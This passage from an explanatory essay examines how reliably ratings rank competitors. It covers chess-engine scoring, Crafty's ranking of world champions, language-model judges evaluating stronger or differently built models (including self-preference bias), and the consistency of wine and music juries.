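CCRL ran these engines on eight processors and against a different set of opponents, so openings alone don't explain the change from the first column to the second. The change from the second column to the third comes only from the scoring, since both columns use the same games. Pohl calculates that scoring by pairs made the gaps 2 to 2.5 times larger and the margins of error only 1.375 times wider.

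Ratings from unbalanced openings measure play from positions that strong players would normally avoid as Black, and an engine gets no credit for steering the game away from them. The size of the rating gaps also depends on which openings the tester chose, and a poor choice wastes games on pairs that end tied. Of Pohl's 60,000 pairs, 19.5% consisted of two draws, and in another 19.4% each engine won once. Two draws tend to come from openings that are too level, and one win each from openings that are too lopsided.

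Scoring by pairs also loses some detail, because winning both games counts the same as winning one and drawing the other. Fishtest, which the Stockfish project uses to test changes to its engine, distinguishes all five possible totals for a pair, from two losses to two wins. According to Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest*, this takes substantially fewer games than treating each game separately. When each engine wins its game as White, the pair is tied, while separate scoring would treat the two opposite results as noise.

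### Changing the unit

Another approach keeps the games but changes how the rating counts them. Ordinary Elo ignores the ratio of wins to losses when the total score is the same, as two real results show. Stockfish's developers give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, which they call convincing despite the small rating gap. *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) reports that Stockfish beat Leela Chess Zero in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship with 35 wins, 18 losses and 47 draws. Both winners scored 58.5%, a 60-point Elo lead, although the first lost about a tenth as often as it won and the second about half as often.

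Normalized Elo divides the lead by the variability of the results:

N = 347 × (score − 0.5) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the result of one game, and the factor 347 makes the new unit match ordinary Elo when gaps are small and there are no draws. If we treat the games as independent, the first match gives 139 normalized points and the second 83. Confirming a lead takes about 464,000/N² games, the same formula as for votes earlier, but now it holds at any draw rate. Fishtest sets its targets in this unit so that the expected length of a test doesn't depend on the draw rate or the openings.

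However, a normalized gap predicts a score only if the draw rate is also known. It also still shrinks as draws increase, though more slowly than an ordinary Elo gap. In the table with three wins per loss, the ordinary gap falls from 191 to 3, while the normalized gap falls from 201 to 25.

Leaving out draws keeps that gap at 191 points throughout, and would give leads of 391 and 116 points in the two real matches. Larry Kaufman, a developer of Komodo, argues that such ratings have the advantage of not shrinking when engines get more time. Ed Schröder, another engine developer, makes the case with an extreme example in *The shogi solution to draws in chess* (2022). An engine that wins 100 games, draws 9,900 and loses none gains only 3 Elo points when draws count, though it has clearly shown it is stronger.

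But without the draws, that engine has a perfect record, which no finite rating fits. The same would be true if it had won one game and drawn the other 9,999. Dropping draws also leaves less data. When Schröder recalculated an engine list this way in *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, Stockfish 13 had 1,203 games left and a margin of error of 51 points.

### Task saturation without rater saturation

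Ratings crowd together at the top of CCRL because the task is saturated. Two engines that both draw from a balanced opening have done equally well, and a better judge would find no difference in the result. The differences return when engines play from harder positions. Stockfish 18 won four times as many game pairs as it lost against version 17, and version 19 won more than three times as many as it lost against version 18. No human can beat any of these programs, but their games still show which is stronger, so surpassing people does not by itself make pairwise ratings stop working.

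However, changing the starting positions changes the task and may also change the engines' ranking. In Banks's September 2026 report, Reckless led Stockfish 18 by 8 points at Chess960 but trailed it by 7 at Chess324. Both gaps are small enough that they could be due to chance, but harder positions may not magnify every engine's strengths equally.

Easy prompts in an arena are like balanced openings, and harder ones might separate models that both answer the easy ones correctly. An arena needs no equivalent of reversing colours, because both models already answer the same prompt.

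The comparison is weaker for ties. A chess draw is an outcome of the game itself, whereas an arena voter who sees no difference may guess. Suppose that 90% of voters guess and the rest pick the stronger model three quarters of the time. The stronger model then wins 52.5% of the votes and leads by 17 points, as in the chess example with 90% draws. But confirming that lead takes about 1,500 votes instead of 150 games, because each guess adds a random win or loss, while a draw always adds half a point. A tie button helps only if these voters press it instead of guessing or choosing by style.

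The chess remedy also depends on a judge that works equally well at every level of difficulty. Checkmate is as easy to verify in a brilliant game as in a poor one. In an arena, a harder prompt may widen the true gap between two models and also make their answers harder to judge. If the gap grows from 50 points to 100 while the voters' discrimination falls from 1 to 0.4, the apparent gap shrinks from 50 points to 40. Harder prompts therefore help only where voters can still recognise the better answer, for example by running the code to see whether it works.

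## Weaker judges ranking stronger players and models

Open-ended work has no result to record, as a chess game does, so someone has to grade the work itself, and that person may not have been able to do it as well. The best evidence that a weaker judge can succeed comes from chess. Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko, computer scientists at the University of Ljubljana, ranked the world champions using a program weaker than many of them.

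### Crafty and the fourteen champions

Game results can't settle which world chess champion was best, because many lived in different eras and never met. In 2006, Guid and Bratko instead compared the quality of the champions' moves, using the open-source program Crafty. They took positions from the title matches of the fourteen champions from Wilhelm Steinitz to Vladimir Kramnik. In each position, Crafty searched 12 plies ahead (a ply is one move by one side) and assigned a value, in pawns, to the champion's move and to the best move it could find. A champion's score was the average difference between the two values, so lower was better. José Raúl Capablanca, who held the title in the 1920s, came first and Steinitz came last.

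Guid and Bratko recall in *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* that readers often objected that Crafty, the program used to rank the champions, was rated only about 2620. Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) responded by repeating the analysis at every search depth from 2 to 12 plies. A program plays worse when it searches less deeply. In a 1982 experiment, one extra ply made a program more than 200 rating points stronger, though the gain shrinks at greater depths. If only a strong judge could rank the champions, their order should not have held when Crafty searched less deeply.

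Guid (2010), in *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving*, reports that eight chess champions kept the same order at almost every search depth: Capablanca, Kramnik, Karpov, Kasparov, Petrosian, Botvinnik, Euwe and Steinitz. Guid also drew 100 random samples of 500 positions per player, and Capablanca had the best score in 95% of the combinations of sample and depth. Even a search of two or three plies ranked the players reasonably well.

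But players with similar scores changed places as the depth changed. The fourteen champions form 91 pairs, and at 12 plies the difference was statistically significant in 48 of them. Of those 48 pairs, 23 included Capablanca or Kramnik, the top two. Among the other twelve champions, only 25 of 66 pairs differed significantly.

The next check used three stronger programs, Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3, on a large sample of the same matches. Every program at every depth ranked Capablanca first, the average of the other champions second, Euwe third and Steinitz last. In 2011, Guid and Bratko repeated the full analysis with Rybka 3, one of the strongest programs of the time, at depths up to 10. The only change in the order of the eight champions was that Rybka 3 ranked Kasparov ahead of Karpov, whom Crafty had ranked higher at all depths. Bobby Fischer also did considerably better under Rybka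 3.

The scores changed much more than the ranking did, so a champion's average error in pawns means little unless we know which program measured it. *Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark for personalised AI models, found a similar pattern with language models as judges. Changing the judge shifted the absolute scores more than it shifted the main ranking.

These checks show that judges of different strength agree, but not that their order is right, because nobody knows the true order of the champions and chess programs may share the same mistakes.

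### Why a fallible judge can be enough

Guid explains the result with a simple model. Suppose that each position has one best move and N inferior ones. A player finds the best move with probability p and the judge finds it with probability j. Both choose at random among the inferior moves when they go wrong, and their errors are independent. The judge then credits the player with the best move in two situations: when both find it, and when both pick the same inferior move. The player's apparent accuracy is

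p′ = pj + (1 − p)(1 − j)/N

If three players find the best move 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, a judge finds it 70% of the time, and there are ten inferior moves, the players' apparent accuracies are 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9%. All three figures are too low, but the order is right. The judge does not favour the third player, even though the two are equally strong.

Each percentage point of true accuracy adds j − (1 − j)/N points of apparent accuracy. This is positive when j exceeds 1/(N + 1), the accuracy of picking moves at random. With ten inferior moves, a judge who finds the best move more than 9.1% of the time will eventually rank the players correctly. The table shows how long that takes for the first two players, with the same 95% margin as earlier and each player judged on separate positions.

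| How often the judge finds the best move | Apparent accuracy of the 90% player | Apparent accuracy of the 80% player | Positions needed per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 96 |
| 70% | 63.3% | 56.6% | 409 |
| 40% | 36.6% | 33.2% | 1,508 |
| 20% | 18.8% | 17.6% | 7,941 |
| 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% | No number is enough |

A weak judge has the same effect as a vote that poorly distinguishes stronger players from weaker ones. The number of chess positions is also limited. Title matches provided more than 5,000 each for Karpov and Botvinnik, but only about 600 for Fischer.

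Guid's second argument allows the judge to be biased. If a judge scores every player too low by the same amount, the bias cancels when we compare two players, and only random variation can put them in the wrong order. Guid estimated Crafty's bias at each depth by comparing the scores with those at 12 plies, and found it nearly equal for all fourteen champions. Guid acknowledges that this supports the argument only if Crafty is unbiased at 12 plies. The comparison would not reveal a preference that Crafty had at every depth.

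The result can fail when a player's errors are not independent of the judge's. Suppose the weakest of the three players shares habits of play with the judge, so it chooses exactly as the judge does in some positions and independently in the rest. The player's true accuracy stays at 70%. But if shared habits determine its move in just 27% of positions, its apparent accuracy rises to 63.3%, level with the player who finds the best move 90% of the time.

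### The case against Crafty

In *Computer analysis of world champions*, Søren Riis (2006), a computer scientist at Queen Mary University of London, argued mainly that using the chess program Crafty to rank world champions measured which champion played most like Crafty. Crafty would get a perfect score by construction. Riis expected the method to rank programs stronger than Crafty in reverse order, since the stronger a program is, the less it plays like Crafty, but he did not test this.

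Riis gave examples of moves that Crafty misjudged. At a search depth of 12 plies, it rated a winning rook move by Fischer 0.41 pawns below its own choice. It marked down a crushing bishop move by Kasparov by more than two pawns and left it out of its top twenty. Riis found no move that Crafty misjudged as badly by Capablanca, whose simpler play Crafty could assess.

Capablanca also came first under the stronger programs, Shredder and both versions of Rybka, so a resemblance to Crafty in particular can't explain his lead. But Kasparov and Fischer, the two players in Riis's examples, both did better under Rybka 3 than under Crafty. That is consistent with the view that Crafty undervalued their play, although many of the champions' scores were too close together for the change to be conclusive.

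Riis also argued that even strong engines would favour safe players over attacking ones. In a drawn position, every move that keeps the draw is equally good against perfect play, and the best practical choice depends on what the opponent will find difficult. A player who seeks complications will make more errors by the engine's count but may still win more games.

Guid and Bratko had tried to correct for this in their original study. They counted a position as difficult if Crafty's choice of best move kept changing as it searched deeper, and gave more weight to changes that greatly affected the evaluation. The champions made more errors in difficult positions, and Capablanca faced far fewer of these than Mikhail Tal did. Guid then calculated each champion's expected error if all of them had faced the same mix of positions. With Capablanca's mix, Kramnik's error was 0.099 pawns and Capablanca's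 0.101. With Tal's, the figures were 0.109 and 0.118. Kramnik ranked first in both cases, so Capablanca's lead seems partly due to the positions he played. However, Crafty measured both the difficulty and the errors, so its limitations affect the correction as well as the original scores.

In *Chess Performance Benchmarking*, Regan, Haworth and Di Fatta accept only a narrower version of the claim. They think the results justify using a weaker judge to rank some pairs of players, with less confidence than a stronger judge would give. Some of the rankings moved with depth, so they see no reason to treat the order at 12 plies as final. They also want evidence for the independence assumption, because an engine's developers may have tuned it on the games of past champions.

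Move grades track playing strength when there are results to compare them with. Regan and colleagues grouped players with Elo ratings near 2100, 2200 and so on up to 2700, and their engine-based measure of competence rose at every step, from 1.07 to 1.32. *London Calling* (2018) also reports that the move values of strong engines correlate very closely with Elo ratings. Later comparisons of the champions have used stronger judges too. *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves* (Friedel, 2017) describes one by the AI researcher Jean-Marc Alliot, who ran a strong engine on 640 processors to analyse 26,000 games. These results support the method but don't show how weak a judge can be and still rank players accurately.

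### Correct solutions by newer models

Language models allow a better test, because harder questions can show which models are stronger. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) starts from questions that no longer separate the leading models. The researchers divided model releases into six-month periods and used the seven or eight models from one period to judge eight from the next. They took up to 100 questions per subject from those that the three strongest older models had all answered correctly. They used only correct solutions, so that correctness could not reveal which model was stronger.

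One of the three strongest older models served as the judge. In each comparison, it read two correct solutions to the same question, including the visible reasoning and any use of software tools, and judged which came from the more capable model. It saw every pair in both orders. The judge also compared the older models with each other. Because the researchers already knew those models' capabilities, they could measure how strongly the judge's choices responded to a given capability gap. This measure, called the judge's discrimination, can't be estimated from votes alone. The researchers used it to convert the judge's choices into a capability estimate for each new model, then compared the estimate with that model's performance on harder questions.

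The squared error averaged 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average capability of the older ones. These correspond to typical errors of about 0.5 and 1.2 units on the study's capability scale. Asking the judge to rate one solution at a time gave an error of 1.01, and a formula based on features such as length and hedging words gave 0.86.

The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes no progress from one period to the next. Some of the improvement may come from the judge noticing that the new models are better in general, without ranking them well against each other. Under a stricter test that also accounted for each method's uncertainty, comparing solutions clearly beat the baseline in coding and cybersecurity but not in science or mathematics.

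The judge's strength doesn't explain where the method worked. The next table uses the study's overall capability estimates to compare the judges with the new models of early 2026.

| Subject | New models rated above the judge | Baseline error | Error from comparing solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | At least 7 of 8 | 1.70 | 0.20 |
| Coding | 6 of 8 | 1.64 | 0.11 |
| Science | 7 of 8 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
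| Mathematics | At most 2 of 8 | 0.41 | 0.57 |

The method beat the baseline in the three subjects where most of the new models were stronger than the judge, but did worse in mathematics, where the judge was stronger than most of them. Its error did not grow in any of the four subjects as new models pulled further ahead of the strongest older model, but the error grew for all the other methods. In coding, comparing solutions also beat the baseline for each of six proprietary models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even with all reasoning hidden.

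The judge made much larger errors on unfamiliar models than on strong ones. In early 2025, the new models included the study's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In mathematics, the squared error was 0.24 for the three new models of the older type and 6.20 for the five reasoning models. The judge placed all five between 2.1 and 3.0 units too low. By the overall estimates, the best of the five was less than 1.9 units above the weakest of the other three, so these errors would put every reasoning model below all three older-type models if the judge placed those three correctly. Removing the reasoning text roughly halved the error, so the unfamiliar format was probably only part of the cause.

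Distance in time had a similar effect. Using models from 2023 to place the science models of early 2026 gave a squared error of 10.39, compared with 0.25 using models from late 2025. In a separate test, the error grew about as much for models older than the judge's generation as for newer ones. This suggests that the judges struggled with models different from themselves, not only with more capable ones.

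### A judge without the answers

*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) shows how badly a ranking can fail. The researchers wrote 755 questions about perovskites, a class of solar-cell material, such as the median efficiency of a group of devices or the number of papers that met some condition. They computed the correct answers from a database of 45,441 device records, then tested six systems built on the same small language model, Qwen3-14B. One system relied on the model's memory alone and was right 4.2% of the time. Four searched the literature and scored between 13.6% and 19.6%, and one that could also query the database scored 52.6%.

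Qwen3-14B then judged each answer correct or incorrect. With the reference answers, its ranking of the six systems had a Kendall's tau correlation of 0.73 with the true ranking. Without them, the correlation was 0.07. Kendall's tau is based on how many pairs two rankings put in the same order. Six systems form 15 pairs, so the judge got 13 right with the reference answers and 8 without, about what guessing would give. It also ranked the memory-only system first.

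The ranking was wrong because the judge's error rates differed between systems. Without reference answers, the judge accepted 45.7% of wrong answers overall and rejected 41.1% of correct ones. If those rates had been the same for every system, the memory-only system would have appeared 46% accurate and the database system 53%, and the expected order of all six systems would have been correct. But the judge accepted 67.9% of the memory-only system's wrong answers, which alone puts that system's apparent accuracy at 65% or more. This is likely because the system and the judge were the same model, so the judge would also rate false figures from the model's memory as plausible.

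The judge saw one answer at a time, so this task differs from an arena vote, and it is not strictly a case of a weaker judge. A much stronger judge, Claude Opus 5.5, did better, ranking the systems perfectly with the reference answers but getting 13 of the 15 pairs right without them. It accepted 46.6% of the database system's wrong answers. That inflated the system's apparent accuracy from 52.6% to 66.4% but didn't change its rank, since it was already the best.

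### Conditions for a reliable ranking

Weaker judges succeeded where they could see evidence of skill in the work. Crafty graded the champions' individual moves, and the judges of the saturated benchmarks saw how a model had reached its answer. Hiding the reasoning roughly tripled the error in coding and science and nearly quadrupled it in cybersecurity, while removing the messages addressed to the user made no significant difference in any subject. By contrast, the perovskite answers were two to five sentences long, and a wrong median does not look wrong. Arena voters mostly compare finished answers, so they may miss the reasoning that helped the benchmark judges most.

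The rankings also combined many separate judgments, but adding more helped only when the errors were random. When the researchers gave the judge more of the saturated mathematics questions from early 2026, its predictions got worse, and in the perovskite study, using 755 questions did not correct the ranking.

The most important condition is that the judge's errors don't depend on which system it is judging. Shared memory broke this condition in the perovskite study, and so did the arrival of reasoning models. A stronger judge can also break it. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026), five language models compared answers, including their own, to reading-comprehension questions. The larger models judged more accurately overall but were more inclined to prefer their own wrong answers. DeepSeek-V3 gave itself 73% of the wins when it deserved 66%, which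 would add about 58 Elo points to its lead.

Even when these conditions hold, judges can rank systems only if the systems differ by enough. *GAUGE* (2026) compared language-model judges with an objective measure of AI agents' success. Every judge recovered the order of the full range of agents, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.94, but none could order the top eleven, which were nearly equal. Stronger judges did no better on those eleven, just as a stronger chess program could not firmly separate champions with similar scores.

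### Is checking easier than doing?

A common explanation for how weaker judges can rank stronger players and models is that checking work is easier than producing it. This is clearly true of some tasks. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives the example of finding a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. Anyone can check a proposed route by following it, but finding one in a large network is hard if the computer science conjecture that P and NP differ is true.

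Language models can also be better at checking advanced mathematics than at writing it. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions and then checked their own steps, with human annotators deciding which steps were correct. All three judged steps correctly more often than they wrote correct ones. If a model had approved every step, its checking accuracy would have equaled the share of steps it wrote correctly, so the models must have flagged more incorrect steps than correct ones. *The Future of Facts* (2026) adds that language models can prefer a stronger model's output to their own without being able to match its quality.

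But the rule has exceptions. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains that producing an answer can be easier than checking one when many answers are correct, because the producer needs only one of them while the checker has to handle every borderline case. The paper also proves that choosing between a correct and an incorrect answer is never harder than verifying one alone, since a judge who can verify answers can test both. This favours pairwise votes, but only when one of the two answers is wrong.

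The rule doesn't explain Crafty's success. Crafty evaluated a champion's move with the same kind of search it used to choose its own, so judging was no easier for it than playing. Crafty still ranked the champions well because its mistakes were spread over thousands of positions and mostly did not favour particular champions.

It also doesn't explain the saturated benchmarks, where every answer was already known to be correct. In one example, two models solved a physics problem, and the judge preferred the model that derived the result to the one that recalled it. The derivation contained a mathematical slip that the judge didn't mention. The judge had recognised a sign of ability without checking the work, and such signs can mislead when a new kind of model works differently.

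The rule fits the perovskite study best. To check a median taken from hundreds of papers, a judge has to repeat the whole task of collecting the figures and calculating the median. With the reference answer, the judge only has to compare two numbers. Giving the small judge eight passages from the literature, which covered only a fraction of the relevant papers, raised its correlation from 0.07 to only 0.33.

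## Wine, music and art juries

The perovskite judge failed without reference answers, and none exist for wine. No instrument measures a wine's quality, and no stronger taster can settle a dispute. Researchers can still test tasters by pouring the same wine several times without telling them. If a taster gives it three different scores, at most one can be right, whatever the wine's true quality.

### The same bottle three times

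Robert Hodgson, a Californian winemaker and retired professor, tested the consistency of judges at the California State Fair's wine competition from 2005 to 2008. Each year, 65 to 70 expert judges took part in panels of four. Each panel tasted 30 samples served together, including some sets of three poured from the same bottle. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) reports that about 10% of the judges kept all three scores within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from Bronze to Gold or wider. Judges gave all three samples the same score only 18% of the time, mostly for wines they rejected.

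Judges who were consistent one year were not reliably consistent the next. That could mean consistency is mostly luck, but the test also measures it crudely. A standard deviation calculated from three scores is typically off by about half, so real differences between judges could easily fail to show up from year to year.

The wine still had a statistically significant effect on scores in 45 of 65 panels. Hodgson tested this with analysis of variance, which divides the spread in a panel's scores into a part due to the wine, a part due to the judge and a random remainder. The awards depended on wine quality alone in only about half of the panels.

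*A maximum entropy estimate of uncertainty about a wine rating* (Bodington, 2023) reports that when a judge rates the same wine repeatedly in one flight, the ratings have an average standard deviation of about 1.3 steps. The fair's scale has ten steps, starting with no award and followed by three grades each of Bronze, Silver and Gold. By Thurstone's formula, if an average judge's typical impressions of two wines are one step apart, the judge will pick the better one about 71% of the time, a gap of roughly 150 Elo points. If they are a full medal apart, like a typical Gold and a typical Silver, the figure is about 95%.

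### How many judges are experts?

Estimates of how many wine judges are competent vary widely, mainly because researchers set different standards. In *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?*, Hodgson (2009) proposed a demanding standard, a weighted kappa of at least 0.7. Weighted kappa measures how well a judge's repeat ratings agree beyond chance, with partial credit for near misses. Fewer than 30% of the judges in two large studies met that standard. In *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges*, Hodgson and Cao (2014) tested whether judges gave identical wines similar awards more often than chance would. Few judges at a major competition passed, and many of those who failed had long experience in the trade.

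*Rate the Raters* (Bodington, 2021) tested only whether judges' scores contained any information, by checking whether 54 judges' scores for 2,811 wines correlated with those of their colleagues. Most correlated strongly, but about 10% of the judges were indistinguishable from a random number generator. By the mixture formula given earlier, a pool in which one vote in ten is a guess loses only a tenth of its margin over 50%. A few random judges therefore do much less damage than the ordinary noise in the other judges' scores.

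The largest of these studies used an Australian training course. Gawell and Godden (2008), in *Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters*, collected scores over 15 years from 571 tasters, three quarters of them winemakers. They hid duplicate wines in large flights. Two thirds of the tasters reproduced their scores for red wines well enough to count as reliable, but only half did so for whites. Most of the consistent tasters used a wide range of scores, so their consistency did not come from rating every wine about the same. Gawell and Godden suggest that the colour of red wine may have helped, since deeper colour tends to go with stronger flavour. If so, part of the tasters' skill with reds came from using a visible cue that happened to be informative.

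### What a panel can average away

Cao and Stokes (2010), in *Evaluation of Wine Judge Performance through Three Characteristics*, separate three ways in which judges can differ. Bias is a tendency to score everything high or low. Discrimination is how far a judge's scores move when quality changes, and variation is the random scatter around them. We can write a judge's score as

score = b + d × quality + e

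where b is the bias, d the discrimination and e a random error with standard deviation v. When one judge compares two wines, b cancels, and by Thurstone's formula only the ratio d/v affects how often the judge picks the better one. A judge who moves two points per unit of quality with a scatter of four points is exactly as useful in a pairwise vote as one who moves one point with a scatter of two.

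Averaging several judges' scores reduces the scatter, and differences in bias matter little if every judge tastes every wine. Gawel and Godden found that the combined scores of three tasters were more consistent than individual scores for red wines, but the gain was less clear for whites. How much averaging helps depends on how well the judges agree. Robert Ashton's *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges* (2012) reports an average correlation of about 0.50 between a judge's own repeated scores and about 0.34 between different judges' scores.

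These two figures show how much of the disagreement is noise. If all judges had the same taste and differed only by random error, two judges would agree with each other as well as each agrees with their own repeat scores, at 0.50. The observed agreement between judges is 0.34, which is 68% of that. Without the noise, their opinions would therefore correlate at about 0.68, so they share much but not all of their taste.

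Panels' average scores agree more closely than individual judges' scores do. If individual judges correlate at 0.34, a standard formula for averages predicts that two separate panels of five would correlate at about 0.72, and two panels of twenty at about 0.91. *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings* (Bodington, 2022) reports that pairs of judges at the California State Fair mostly correlated between 0.3 and 0.7. But judges there may discuss a wine and then rate it again, and scores given after a discussion are not independent.

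### Thirteen competitions, little agreement on gold

Although panels agree this well, competitions often give gold medals to different wines. *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions* (Hodgson, 2009) found that 47% of the 2,440 wines that entered more than three competitions won at least one gold, but 84% of those gold medallists won no award in another competition.

Pure luck could produce both figures. Suppose a producer enters a wine in four competitions, and each one gives gold to 15% of its entries at random and nothing to 43%. The chance of at least one gold is 1 − 0.85⁴, or 48%, and about 84% of the winners would get no award from at least one other competition. Judges with some real skill might also produce these figures, so Hodgson looked at how many golds each wine collected. He found that winning gold at one competition was statistically independent of winning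 it at another, whereas some wines would have won repeatedly if judges could reliably recognise gold-medal quality.

That is far worse than we would expect from the agreement between judges. If the panels' scores at two competitions correlated at 0.72 and each panel gave gold to the best 15%, an entry that won gold at one would have roughly a 54% chance of winning gold at the other, compared with 15% if the scores were independent.

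Part of the explanation is probably that producers enter their better wines in many competitions. Those wines differ less from each other than the wines in a typical flight do, so the same noise hides more of the differences between them. Competitions also apply different standards. *Quality Certification under Uncertainty* (De Nicolò and Dubois, 2025) compares five leading international competitions and shows that 90 points earns a gold at three of them and a silver at the other two. Two of the five give medals to about 30% of entries, while two others give them to more than 80%. Differences in strictness alone would not make golds independent, though, because the best wines should still win more often at every competition.

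Wine judges' judgments therefore track quality when the wines span the full range, but seem to stop tracking it among the best wines, as happened with the AI judges in *GAUGE*.

### Are juries better at spotting bad wine?

Hodgson's judges were more consistent about what they disliked than about what they liked. A natural explanation is that faults such as vinegar or a mouldy cork have distinct smells that tasters train to recognise, whereas excellence has no single sign. If so, judges would find it harder to tell wines apart as quality rose, as with the soft ceiling described earlier.

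But the medal scale could produce the same result with no change in perception. Every rejected wine gets the same rating, "no award", whether it narrowly missed Bronze or was undrinkable. A judge's impression of a terrible wine can vary a lot from glass to glass without reaching Bronze. In the next table, the judge's impressions vary by 1.3 steps for every wine, good or bad.

| The wine's typical quality | Chance of three identical ratings |
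|---|---|
| In the middle of a mid-scale grade | 5% |
| Half a step below the Bronze line | 29% |
| One step below | 48% |
| Two steps below | 83% |
| Three steps below | 97% |

If three quarters of the wines were in the middle of the scale and a quarter were 1.2 steps below the Bronze line, judges would repeat their scores exactly about 18% of the time, which matches Hodgson's figure. Most of those repeats would be rejections. Scores piling up at the floor are therefore enough to explain the asymmetry, but I chose the mixture to fit, so the match doesn't prove that they caused it.

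The top of the scale should have the same effect, since a wine far above the cutoff for the highest Gold would also get the same rating every time, but few wines are that good. De Nicolò and Dubois analysed 124 dry white wines from the 2022 Citadelles du Vin, a French competition. The average score was 87.25 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 3.24. The worst wine was 4.8 standard deviations below the average, while the best was only 2.1 above it. Among 340 reds, the worst was 3.4 below and the best 2.2 above. Bad wines are easier to pick out partly because they lie further from the rest.

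The long tail of bad wines disappeared when De Nicolò and Dubois adjusted for each judge's average and spread. The adjustment removes the effect of strict juries, but it would also hide a terrible wine, so the disappearance doesn't show whether strict juries created the tail. A terrible wine widens the judge's spread, which shrinks its adjusted distance from the judge's average. In a flight of 15 wines, that distance can be at most √14, or about 3.7 standard deviations, so no adjusted score could have been 4.8 standard deviations below the average.

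Jeff Bodington, a wine-rating analyst, proposes a "vinegar axiom", which holds that even low-skill judges can identify a very flawed wine and will then agree with high-skill ones (Bodington, 2025, in *Wine Stars & Bars*). He adds that judges could be just as unanimous about the best wine if all the others were vinegar. Here too, judges agree because one wine is much better or worse than the rest.

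The existing evidence therefore doesn't establish a perceptual limit. A direct test would give judges pairs of poor wines and pairs of fine wines that differ by the same amount, perhaps by adding measured amounts of the same substance. Rankings built from pairwise votes would not be affected by a floor in the medal scale, because a pairwise vote has no bottom category, but they would be affected if judges really were worse at telling excellent entries apart.

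### Better scoring, and its limits

If juries can't separate close scores, a competition can stop pretending that they do. De Nicolò and Dubois propose a rating system that first puts judges on a common scale, then calculates the smallest difference between two wines that counts as statistically significant:

smallest significant difference = t × √(2v/n)

Here v is the variance of the random error, n is the number of judges per wine, and t is about 2 for a 95% standard. With five judges, the smallest significant difference averaged 1.94 points for white wines and 2.06 for reds. A wine with 91 points is therefore not significantly better than one with 89.5, even if a medal threshold at 90 separates them. Because n is under a square root, halving the smallest significant difference to about one point would take 20 judges per wine.

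The system then groups wines into classes about as wide as that difference. A conventional split by percentile would have given 31 white wines 6 golds, 6 silvers and 19 bronzes, while the new classes gave them 1 gold, 8 silvers and 22 bronzes. Among the reds, golds fell from 17 to 6.

This still leaves some arbitrary lines. The classes for the whites were 1.65 points wide, which puts one boundary at 90.75, so a wine with 90.8 points ranks a class above one with 90.7. Using a common scale also means assuming that the juries received equally good wines on average. Average scores for the red juries ran from 81.4 to 91.0, and the scores alone can't show whether a low average came from a strict jury or a poor batch. Putting the judges on a common scale replaced 8 of the 31 white medallists.

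Adding up scores also gives a judge who scores from 5 to 19 more influence on the total than one who stays between 12 and 15. Rankings and pairwise votes give each judge equal weight but discard how strongly the judge felt. Bodington favours the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to whole rankings and estimates each wine's chance of being a judge's first choice.

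Bodington's example is the 1976 Judgment of Paris, a blind tasting in which a Californian Chardonnay, Chateau Montelena, beat leading white Burgundies. Each wine's official total was the sum of nine judges' scores out of 20, and the top three of the ten white wines finished within 15 points of each other. Bodington notes that nearly 2 billion different sets of scores could produce some of those totals, and asks whether the apparent consensus was an illusion.

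Kendall's W is a better guide to whether the judges agreed than the number of possible sets, which runs to billions for a middling total even when all nine judges agree. W ranges from 0 for no agreement on the order to 1 for identical rankings, and Bodington calculated 0.43. For ten wines and at least nine judges, chance would produce a value that high less than once in a thousand tastings. A W of 0.43 corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.36 between judges, close to Ashton's figure for wine judges in general. The judges did share a view of the wines, but talking during the tasting may have increased their agreement.

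### Cues from outside the glass

Blind tasting hides the label and the price but leaves other cues. In his 2022 review, Bodington describes an experiment in which judges rated New Jersey wines higher when they believed the wines came from California, and Californian wines lower when they believed the wines came from New Jersey. In another experiment, with more than 3,000 novices, the colour of the lighting and the music changed their ratings.

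Expertise doesn't always protect against such effects. The order in which people taste wines can affect which they prefer, and knowledgeable tasters were more prone than novices to favour the first and last wines. Medal thresholds also influence scores. Among 8,400 ratings at one Portuguese competition, unusually many fell just below the thresholds for Bronze, Silver and Gold, which suggests that judges decided on a medal before choosing a score.

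These cues distort a ranking to different degrees. Lighting affects every wine in the room, so it mostly changes the scores rather than the order. A random serving order favours different wines on different days, so its effect averages out over many tastings. A cue that always accompanies the same wine, such as its colour, creates a consistent bias in that wine's favour, like the shared preference for confident prose described earlier.

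### When the playing order affects the winner

The Queen Elisabeth Competition in Brussels, one of the most demanding contests for young pianists and violinists, provides a natural experiment on playing order. Twelve finalists play, two per evening, in an order drawn by lot, so the order should be unrelated to ability.

*Expert Opinion and Compensation* (Ginsburgh and van Ours, 2003) found that playing order nevertheless helped predict the pianists' final ranking, with early performers at a disadvantage. One possible reason is that every finalist plays a new concerto written for the occasion, which the jury hears for the first time on the opening evening and knows much better by the end of the week. Jurors also score each performance before hearing the later ones, so they may hold back high marks at the start.

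Ginsburgh and van Ours then used the lottery to test whether a higher ranking itself advances a career. Pianists who ranked higher because of a favorable slot had more success later, although the slot was unrelated to how well they played. This makes it hard to check a jury's rankings against the pianists' later careers, because the rankings influenced those careers. The same could happen with AI models if a high leaderboard rank attracts users whose adoption then seems to confirm the rank.

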